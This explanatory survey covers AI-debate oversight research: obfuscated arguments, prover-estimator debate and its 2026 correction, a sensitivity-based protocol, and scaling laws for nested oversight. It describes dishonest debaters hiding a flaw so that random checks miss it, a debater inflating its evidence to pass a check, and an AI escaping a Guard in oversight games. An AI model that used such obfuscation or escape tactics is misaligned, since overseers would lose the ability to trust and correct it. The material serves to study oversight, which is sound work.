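The standard example is a number known not to be prime. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 has smaller factors, but the calculation does not show that they are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even on numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas finding the factors of such numbers takes vastly longer.

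Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in only one range. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one claim is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. He picks a range, and Alice splits it into ten again. If he picked a range with no factor, all her later claims about it are true and he has already lost.

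If one of ten sub-claims is false at each of three levels, choosing at random finds the flaw with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or once in 1,000 plays, and Alice wins the other 999. A 617-digit number would need about 300 levels.

Bob can present a proof that the primality test is reliable. Alice can reply that some step must be wrong, although she can't say which, and the judge then hears the same complaint from both sides. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this reply would work, because Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring, so if Alice can't find an error, there probably isn't one.

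The example also depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor. Scott Aaronson repeated it in a blog comment that he later struck through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). The claims that RSA was broken were false, as Martin reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The result behind the rumour concerned lattice-based encryption instead.

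That autumn, Google also published a paper by its Cogentic system that, if its proof is correct, improves on the 1992 bound for the time factoring takes, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). On a scale where 0 means polynomial time and 1 means exponential time, the proven bound would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The best practical method was already thought to run about that fast. Engineers also used that method to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number, in about two weeks for roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,”* (2026) mentions that an 896-bit number was factored the same month. RSA-2048 is still far too large to factor, so the example still works.

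### Obfuscation in debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while running debates between people on physics questions. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debaters' help. Changing the rules stopped most of the dishonest debaters' tricks. Cross-examination prevented a debater from changing what a word meant halfway through, and a small penalty for choosing the next topic discouraged debaters from asking the same question forever. None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments, which the researchers could construct for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string.

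The honest arguments looked fairly similar to the dishonest ones. One had around 30 parts when less than half of it had been drawn. At the points where the argument ended, the debaters' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for somebody new to the subject. But the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs than of how often it does.

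Their recipe for such arguments uses no number theory. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". Treating her other claim in the same way gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

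A fast factoring method would remove the best-known example of the problem without solving it, because Alice only needs a supply of relevant statements that neither side can settle.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would find any flaw in it. Such arguments are either small or robust enough to survive many errors. In terms of complexity classes, debaters who run in polynomial time reach only MA, the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check using coin flips. In the earlier theorems, debate reached PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano suspect that iterated amplification has the same limitation.

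Bob could try to argue that Alice's whole approach is suspicious. Experts often develop such suspicions after solving many similar problems, but it is hard to turn that experience into steps a beginner can check.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the problem into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

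The amounts at stake grow from round to round by a factor ρ, which measures how fragile an honest argument is allowed to be. With ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 3, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that yes is correct. The program draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice earns 1/256 if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
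3. Bob gives a probability for every possible pattern of true and false sub-claims. Together these determine a probability for each sub-claim on its own.
4. The program draws one pattern from Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the claim that Alice split. If she said "too low", she earns the stake multiplied by the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount.
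5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it. The stakes in the three rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4.
6. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last sub-claim is too high or too low, and a human judges that sub-claim. The stake is now 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. If he gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and then gives sub-claim probabilities that imply 0.5, Alice earns 0.2 times the stake on average, provided she said 0.3 was too low. The first three rounds therefore test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, and only the last round compares them with human judgement. In that round, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts for the human to judge, so she cannot adapt them to the debate.

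### Provability and stability

The theorem places two conditions on honest arguments. One is that the decomposition must be provable, which means that Alice can use a single strategy to correctly answer the original question, every sub-claim in the tree, and the factual questions at the bottom.

It is ρ-stable if small errors in the sub-claims lead to an error at most ρ times as large in the conclusion. More precisely, if Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth, his probabilities must give the wrong verdict at most ρ × ε of the time.

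Suppose a conclusion is based on 12 true sub-claims and holds unless at least three of them fail. If Bob gives each one a 5% chance of being false, he expects 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 failures. A wrong verdict requires at least three failures, so the verdict is wrong at most 0.6 / 3 = 20% of the time. This is 4 × 5%, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion requires all 12 sub-claims, a single failure overturns it, so the verdict can be wrong up to 60% of the time and ρ = 12. For more complicated rules, ρ is the solution of a linear program, which Li and colleagues later made central to their own protocol.

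Without provability, a trick would make stability almost meaningless. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language summary of the protocol, Irving noted that Alice could otherwise rewrite any problem in terms of polynomials. This would produce plenty of redundant evidence, but she would have no idea whether any of it was true.

### Why honesty pays

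The first half of Theorem 6.1 is a completeness guarantee. Suppose the decomposition is provable on all but a fraction γ of questions, and stable on all but a fraction γ. Then there is an honest Alice who earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, however powerful Bob is. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁴ = 1/256.

An honest Bob pays her exactly that, because the opening draw matches her answer and she has nothing to correct afterwards. Now suppose the right answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of 0. He saves 1/256 on the opening draw. To stay consistent in the first round, his probabilities for the sub-claims must imply that the claim is certainly false, which by stability requires an error of at least 1/4 on some sub-claim. Alice knows the answers, so she picks the sub-claim with the largest error. Bob then needs an error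 of at least 1/16 in the second round and 1/64 in the third. He can go back to telling the truth at any point:

| When Bob starts telling the truth | Error in his previous probability | Stake | What he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| **Second round** | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| **Third round** | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| **Never, so the human corrects him** | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

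He loses 1/64 in every case, four times what he saved. The stakes grow by the same factor by which he can shrink his error.

The same stakes do not protect a fragile argument. If the conclusion needs all 12 sub-claims at each level, Bob can reduce his error to 1/12, then 1/144, then 1/1,728. The human's correction lowers his payoff by only 1/1,728, which is less than the 1/256 he gained, so dismissing a true claim still benefits him. Setting the stakes for ρ = 12 would restore Alice's guarantee but reduce it to 1/20,736.

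### Why obfuscation does not

The other half of the theorem is about soundness. For every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to the fraction of questions she answers correctly divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions can therefore earn at most 0.9/256 + η on average. Soundness doesn't require provability or stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing a fragile decomposition or one full of questions that nobody can answer.

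In the ten-range example, Bob starts by giving a probability of 0 that the number is prime. When Alice lists her ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with his opening estimate, and it gives each range a 0.9 probability of being empty. Alice picks a range and has to say whether 0.9 is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 times the stake one time in ten. On average she earns nothing, and the same is true if she says "too high".

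After two more rounds, Bob assigns a probability of 0.999 to the final range containing no factor. The human finds a factor there once in 1,000 plays, and Alice still earns zero on average. In plain recursive debate, she would have won 999 out of 1,000 plays with the same argument.

In this example Alice knows nothing about where the factor is, so equal probabilities are enough. In a pull request full of bugs, she might have some idea which functions are the worst, and Bob's probabilities have to reflect that. The proof requires that any test Alice could carry out give nearly the same average result whether the program uses the true answers or answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Bob can meet this requirement without knowing the true answers, as long as his probabilities reflect everything Alice could work out about them from what she knows.

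Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this Bob by a method called online gradient descent:

1. Begin with equal probabilities for all 2^q patterns of true and false sub-claims.
2. Look for a test, using a few calls to Alice, that separates these probabilities from the truth by at least δ on average.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and search again.

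The search ends after O(2^q/δ²) shifts, and after that, no test Alice could run works. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each shift requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and limits how large he has to be, but training would have to find him in some other way.

It also assumes that Bob can access whatever Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, or a very different model, the guarantee no longer applies.

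### What holds at equilibrium, and what it costs

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε = 1%. Of the possible 5% of errors, up to 2% comes from questions without a provable and stable decomposition, 1% comes from the margin η in Bob's play, and 2% allows for training that only gets close to an equilibrium.

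To count as "close", Alice's payoff must be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the equilibrium value. In this example that tolerance is only 1/25,600, while the stake at the human check is 1. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out that lying gives a higher payoff on a particular question.

The theorem bounds Bob's size by a multiple of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

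where n is the length of the question and each unit may include a call to Alice. For 12 sub-claims, 2^(3q) is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. With η = 1/25,600, dividing by η² multiplies this by another 655 million, and the bound exceeds 10¹⁹ before the other factors. A complete search of the tree would examine 12³ = 1,728 endpoints.

A deeper tree does not necessarily help. The bound grows with depth like ρ^(2d), because η has to shrink along with Alice's payoff, while the tree grows like q^d. The theorem can therefore guarantee a saving in deep trees only if ρ² is smaller than q. With ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 sub-claims, which puts 2^(3q) above 2 × 10¹⁵. These are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might be far smaller, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

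The stronger practical argument for prover-estimator debate is that its debates teach the models something more often. If Bob chooses at random in plain recursive debate, a developer has to run about q^d debates before one exposes a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that prover-estimator debate needs only a number proportional to ρ^d. For the argument with 12 sub-claims, that reduces the number of debates from about 1,728 to a constant multiple of 64.

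### The correction of July 2026

The first preprint, from June 2025, contained an error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. In the original protocol, Bob estimated the probability of the second sub-claim given the answer that the program had drawn for the first, then the probability of the third given the answers for the first two, and so on. The next round started from the conditional probability of the sub-claim Alice picked.

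The ten ranges show how a lying Alice could exploit this. In one draw out of ten, the first nine ranges are drawn as empty. Bob is sure that there is a factor, so given those nine answers he has to assign probability 0 to the tenth range being empty. Alice picks the tenth range and says "too low". If the human then checks that range, she earns the full stake nine times in ten and loses nothing the tenth time. Bob has to defend an estimate that depends on the draw, even though the draw came from his own probabilities and contains no information about where the factor is.

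The corrected protocol uses each sub-claim's marginal probability, which doesn't depend on what the program draws for the others. Bob's probability for the tenth range is then always 0.9, so Alice can't profit from a lucky draw.

The correction requires Bob to write out his probabilities for all the patterns, which raises the exponential factor in the computation he needs from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q). It also lowers the guaranteed accuracy at equilibrium from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

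The correction also changed what counts as a stable argument. The original theorem required ρ = 1/2, so that errors halved at each step towards the conclusion. With marginal probabilities, ρ cannot be below 1 if the conclusion depends on the sub-claims at all. Bob can always suppose that the evidence fails all at once, so a 1% doubt about each piece can become a 1% doubt about the conclusion. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow, but the payoff for honesty then shrinks with every level. Plentiful evidence still helps. If a majority vote decides the conclusion and every piece of evidence is sound, ρ is at most 2 regardless of the number of pieces.

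### Does it solve the problem?

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments defeat recursive decomposition. Barnes also found the paper's title, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate", "a bit misleading".

Jacob Pfau, a coauthor of the safety case sketch, asked why. He reasoned that if people had thought of obfuscation as a way for liars to win, a protocol in which lying is not a winning strategy should change their minds. Barnes answered that obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every long argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is to still accept the honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

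The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, but it also removes the guarantee for an honest Alice whose only argument is long and fragile. Barnes observed that the original stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof where every step has to be right. The corrected condition makes this a matter of degree, but when an argument needs all its sub-claims, ρ equals q and the protocol does no better than a random search of the tree.

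Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable because obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. They might be hard to construct for most claims, or an honest debater might usually be able to find a short and stable argument instead. The second possibility has exceptions. For example, a model that learned to translate a language without paired texts may know that a translation is right but have no compact argument for it. Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

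The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about primality is right, but they have no comparable way to tell which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference would let a judge trust some arguments that are both long and fragile.

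Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The summary had already noted that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments, and had left open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Irving added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscation, so researchers had not studied it in enough detail. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and wanted researchers to test whether a protocol gets the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

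## Choosing which sub-claim to check by how much the conclusion depends on it

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average, so it may still reward a lie on a particular question. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same stable arguments, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately. Bob works out how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim and uses the result to choose which to check. He no longer estimates how likely each one is to be true.

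In their example, an AI system has done a social science research project. Its paper makes a statistical assumption, which the judge will accept if most of the literature supports it. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers. Each gives one sub-claim, "this paper is correct and supports the assumption", and Alice says that 66 of them are true.

If most of the papers do not support the assumption, at most 49 sub-claims are true, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false sub-claim would be enough to change the conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 2%.

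### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing only Alice's answers on that set reverses the conclusion. With 66 papers in favour, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight Bob can assign to the sub-claims so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Here he can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With two thirds of the papers in favour, this total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

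We can also get this number by putting weights on the blocks. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as the largest total weight the blocks can have if no sub-claim carries more than 1, where a sub-claim carries the weight of every block that contains it. Writing tᵢ for the weight of sub-claim i and w(B) for the weight of block B, the two linear programs are:

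- **Weights on blocks:** maximise Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.
- **Weights on sub-claims:** minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

Li and colleagues use the maximum as the definition, and the minimum is its dual. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) point out in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that the two are equal by linear programming duality.

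The intuition comes from a zero-sum game in which a liar chooses a sensitive block to lie about and a checker chooses one sub-claim to inspect. The checker wins if that sub-claim is in the block. If the sensitivity is ρ, dividing each set of weights by ρ turns it into a mixed strategy. The checker can then guarantee winning with probability at least 1/ρ, and the liar can keep that probability from being any higher. Aaronson used a game of this kind in *Quantum Certificate Complexity* to study how many queries a quantum computer needs to verify a claim.

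Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, place the measure between two simpler ones. The lower bound is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is three here because 66 papers contain at most three separate groups of 17. The upper bound is the number of sub-claims someone would have to confirm to be certain of the conclusion, which is 50.

### A majority and a conjunction

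The rule and Alice's answers together determine the sensitivity:

| Rule | Sub-claims Alice says are true | Fewest false ones that change the conclusion | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority of 99** | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| **Majority of 99** | 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| **Majority of 99** | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| **Majority of 99** | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
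| **All 99 must hold** | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If Alice says that all q claims in a conjunction are true, the sensitivity is q, because each claim is a sensitive block by itself and so needs a weight of 1. If she says that the conjunction is false, the sensitivity is only 1. For example, if she says that a proof fails because step 40 is wrong, Bob can put all his weight on step 40.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the assumption also requires the data to be genuine, and Alice says they are. That sub-claim gets a weight of 1, each of the 66 papers still gets 1/17, and the total is about 4.9. Bob then checks the data about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. If he chose uniformly among all 100 sub-claims, he would find forged data only 1% of the time. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues corresponds to equal weights. If a conclusion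 survives errors in a fraction ε of the answers, its sensitivity is at most 1/ε. Chen and colleagues' protocol needs the whole computation written down at the start, whereas here Alice can decompose claims as the debate proceeds.

Choosing a good rule in advance isn't enough to keep the sensitivity low. Kulkarni and Tal prove that if a rule can give either verdict and all n sub-claims play equivalent roles in it, as in a majority vote, some pattern of answers has a sensitivity of at least √n, which is nearly 10 for 99 sub-claims. Bob therefore has to calculate the sensitivity at the answers Alice actually gives.

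### One round of the protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the combining rule, the depth d and a limit ρ on the sensitivity. Alice then answers the original question, and each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the rule applied to these answers does not give the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
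3. Otherwise, Bob divides his weights by their total and uses the results as probabilities to pick a sub-claim. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, the human answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

With 99 papers and ρ = 4, Alice needs to claim at least 66 supporting papers. If she claims 65, the sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.06, and she loses at once.

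A dishonest Bob might call a stable step too sensitive, so the judge needs a way to check his objection. Weights on blocks can serve as proof. If Alice claims 50 papers out of 99, Bob can point out that changing any one of the 50 would change the conclusion. That gives 50 separate blocks, so the sensitivity is at least 50. He cannot produce such a proof against a stable step, because no permitted weights on the blocks add up to more than the true sensitivity.

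In the earlier argument about RSA-2048, Alice claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor. This claim is a conjunction with a sensitivity of 10, so with ρ = 4 she loses in the first round, and nobody has to find the factor. Alice could instead hide her lies in a majority vote, where neither side knows which 17 papers are flawed. Bob can still pick sub-claims with the right probabilities, because the weights depend only on the rule and Alice's answers.

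### Why a false claim gets caught

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses a run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does.

1. At least one of her answers to the sub-claims is wrong. If they were all right, the rule would give the right answer to the claim, but it gives hers.
2. Her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those answers would make the rule give the right answer instead of hers.
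3. Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ. He therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. When he does, she starts the next round defending a wrong answer.

The bound of 1/ρ holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so we can multiply it over d rounds without assuming independence. With probability at least 1/ρᵈ, Alice either fails a check along the way or reaches the end with a wrong answer, which the human catches.

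Step 1 relies on the combining rule, so if most of the literature is mistaken about the assumption, Alice can answer every sub-claim truthfully and still reach a false conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a decomposition is valid, and a debater who proposes one that the rule does not accept loses immediately. Their assumption seems reasonable for simple logical steps, but scientists argue about inferences like "most papers support it, so it is true."

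### 293 runs and a tree of 970,299 questions

With q = 99 and d = 3, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints. With ρ = 4, one run catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. If Alice lies, she escapes detection in n runs with probability at most (63/64)ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 293. Each run requires at most one human answer, so 293 answers are enough for 99% confidence. Even if she remembers earlier runs and changes her lies, her chance of being caught in the next run is still at least 1/64.

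An honest Alice never loses if the claim has a suitable tree whose sub-claims she can answer and the human never errs. The rule gives the answer she is defending, the sensitivity is within the limit, and every answer she gives is true, so the human will agree with her whichever sub-claim Bob picks. The developer therefore accepts Alice's answer only if she wins all 293 runs. A majority vote could accept a liar's answer, because a liar may win 63 runs out of 64.

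Aaronson similarly defines a randomised verifier as one that always accepts a true claim and rejects a false one at least half the time. Reaching that rejection rate takes 45 runs here. Aaronson also proves that letting the verifier occasionally reject true claims would reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor.

Checking takes more runs when more delicate arguments are allowed. At a depth of 3, reaching 99% confidence takes 574 runs for ρ = 5 and 4,603 for ρ = 10. Depth matters even more, and with ρ = 4 and ten levels, the same confidence takes about 4.8 million runs. That is a tiny fraction of the 99¹⁰ endpoints, but far more answers than people could give for one question.

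The debaters' work in each run is modest. In the example, Alice answers 99 sub-claims in each of three rounds. Bob only needs to solve a linear program, which is trivial for a majority vote because the vote is symmetric. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's size would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷, or about 10⁸⁹. A complicated rule could still make the linear program hard to solve, since the program has one constraint per sensitive block and 99 sub-claims have 2⁹⁹ subsets. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

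### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker. It sees Alice's whole tree, can talk to her as much as it likes, and asks the oracle up to m questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion, yet change the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

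m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, any protocol needs at least 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, so no other protocol could reduce the number by more than a factor of about five.

For a single step, the proof uses the liar's side of the zero-sum game. The liar can pick a sensitive block at random so that each sub-claim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ. So no matter how the checker distributes its questions, some sensitive block receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of them on average. If only the answers in that block change, the checker can notice only by asking about one of them.

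In a deeper tree, we choose a neglected block of sub-claims at the top, then a neglected block below each of those, and so on. The share of the checker's attention that falls on the chosen sub-claims shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level, reaching 1/ρᵈ at the bottom, after d levels. Changing the answers there reverses the chosen sub-claims one level up, and eventually the conclusion.

This multiplication works only if the weights are fractional. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a function of six variables that has at most four separate sensitive blocks for any input. If we nest it inside itself k times, the number of separate blocks grows like 4.5ᵏ, so multiplying by four at each level would underestimate it.

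The theorem assumes that the questions at the endpoints are all different, since 99 copies of one question need only one answer. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box that the debaters and judge can only query. Talking to Alice for longer does not help much either. Aaronson cites a result by Raz and colleagues that unlimited rounds of conversation with a single prover save no queries compared with one message.

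The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, and Bob can answer his own by predicting what people would say, so it isn't a bound on human labour alone. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 debate protocol could need only one human answer for the whole tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 endpoints. The bound is also compatible with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' finding that a judge may need to read only about log n bits, because that figure excludes the bits Bob examines and assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

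### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In this protocol, one honest strategy for Bob works against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate he has to adapt his strategy to each Alice. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters.

This is true for Alice because she always wins when she is honest and has a suitable tree. It is only approximately true for Bob. He loses to an honest Alice whatever he does. Against a lying Alice, if he knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better in a single run by picking it every time than by following the weights. But over 293 runs, the prescribed strategy catches a liar at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy can improve on it by more than one percentage point.

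### Correct arguments that still lose

The new protocol handles the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, because a step is ρ-stable precisely when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. A correct proof with 99 necessary steps still fails Bob's check, so if Alice loses on sensitivity, this shows only that her argument was delicate. If she loses at the human check, she gave a false answer. Buhl and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that instability in prover-estimator debate does not lead to false outputs, but that a protocol that gives no answer to many relevant questions isn't very useful.

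Honesty is Alice's dominant strategy only on questions where she knows a stable argument. Suppose 55 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so the conclusion is true but the argument is delicate, with a sensitivity of about 9.2. If Alice reports 55, she loses immediately. If she reports 66, she passes the check, and Bob picks one of her 11 false sub-claims only one time in six, so she wins five runs out of six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her conclusion is correct, but training on single runs would teach her to inflate her evidence.

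Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This reasoning applies better to literature reviews than to mathematics, where each step can be certain. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and to debate only the fuzzier ones.

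Another option is to drop one of the lower bound's premises. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could open the black box as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires, since this would mean reading the "code" of human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

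## Chains of overseers and the chance that every link holds

The guarantees for debate require an honest debater who can roughly match the dishonest one, and a human who can settle the small question left at the end. Nested oversight is meant for systems that may be too capable for people to supervise this way. People first check an AI system slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, that system oversees a stronger one, which later oversees a stronger one still. Recursive reward modelling is similar in that each trained agent helps people evaluate the next.

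Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how likely such a chain is to hold from end to end. They wanted a number because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. The United States, for example, requires a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Most earlier claims about nested oversight were qualitative.

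### A single link

In their model, each link is a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and the stronger system it supervises, the Houdini. The Houdini tries to get past the Guard, and one of them wins. Each has an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, and the difference between the ratings determines the overseer's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

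Here G is the overseer's rating and H is the stronger system's. An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time. Every 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten, so an overseer would have to be 1,600 points ahead to lose only about once in 10,000 games.

Each rating measures skill at one game in one role, so a model has one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

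They expect skill to depend on general ability g in three phases. Up to a threshold g₁, skill stays at a floor E₁. It then rises in a straight line until ability reaches a second threshold g₂, and from there it stays at a ceiling E₂. Between the thresholds,

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁).

If skill stays at 1000 up to an ability of 1100, then rises linearly to 1400 at an ability of 1300 and stays there, the slope α is 2, and a model with an ability of 1200 has a skill of 1200. Familiar games have similar plateaus. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

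### Fitting the curves

Every model plays both roles against every other model, which gives a table of win rates. Engels and colleagues find the ratings that best reproduce the table, then fit a curve for each role. The full curve has four adjustable parameters, but a straight line fits just as well if the data show no plateau. They choose between the two shapes with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter.

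To check that the three phases occur, the researchers used a counting game. Two players count upwards from 1, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game, and played the programs against each other. Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose with model ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. As expected, programs written by the strongest models also did better when they went first.

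The fit was worse for weaker models. Engels and colleagues suspect that Arena ratings partly reflect how pleasant people find a model's answers. The counting game is a good test of the upper plateau because its perfect strategy is known. Nobody knows the perfect strategy for the oversight games, so we can't independently determine where their plateaus lie.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues list 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1103, to a version of ChatGPT-4o with a rating of 1377. The table gives the result of each game, with the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 Arena points above the first overseer:

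| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Adversary's skill as ability rises | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | Rises | Rises more steeply | 10.0% |
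| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

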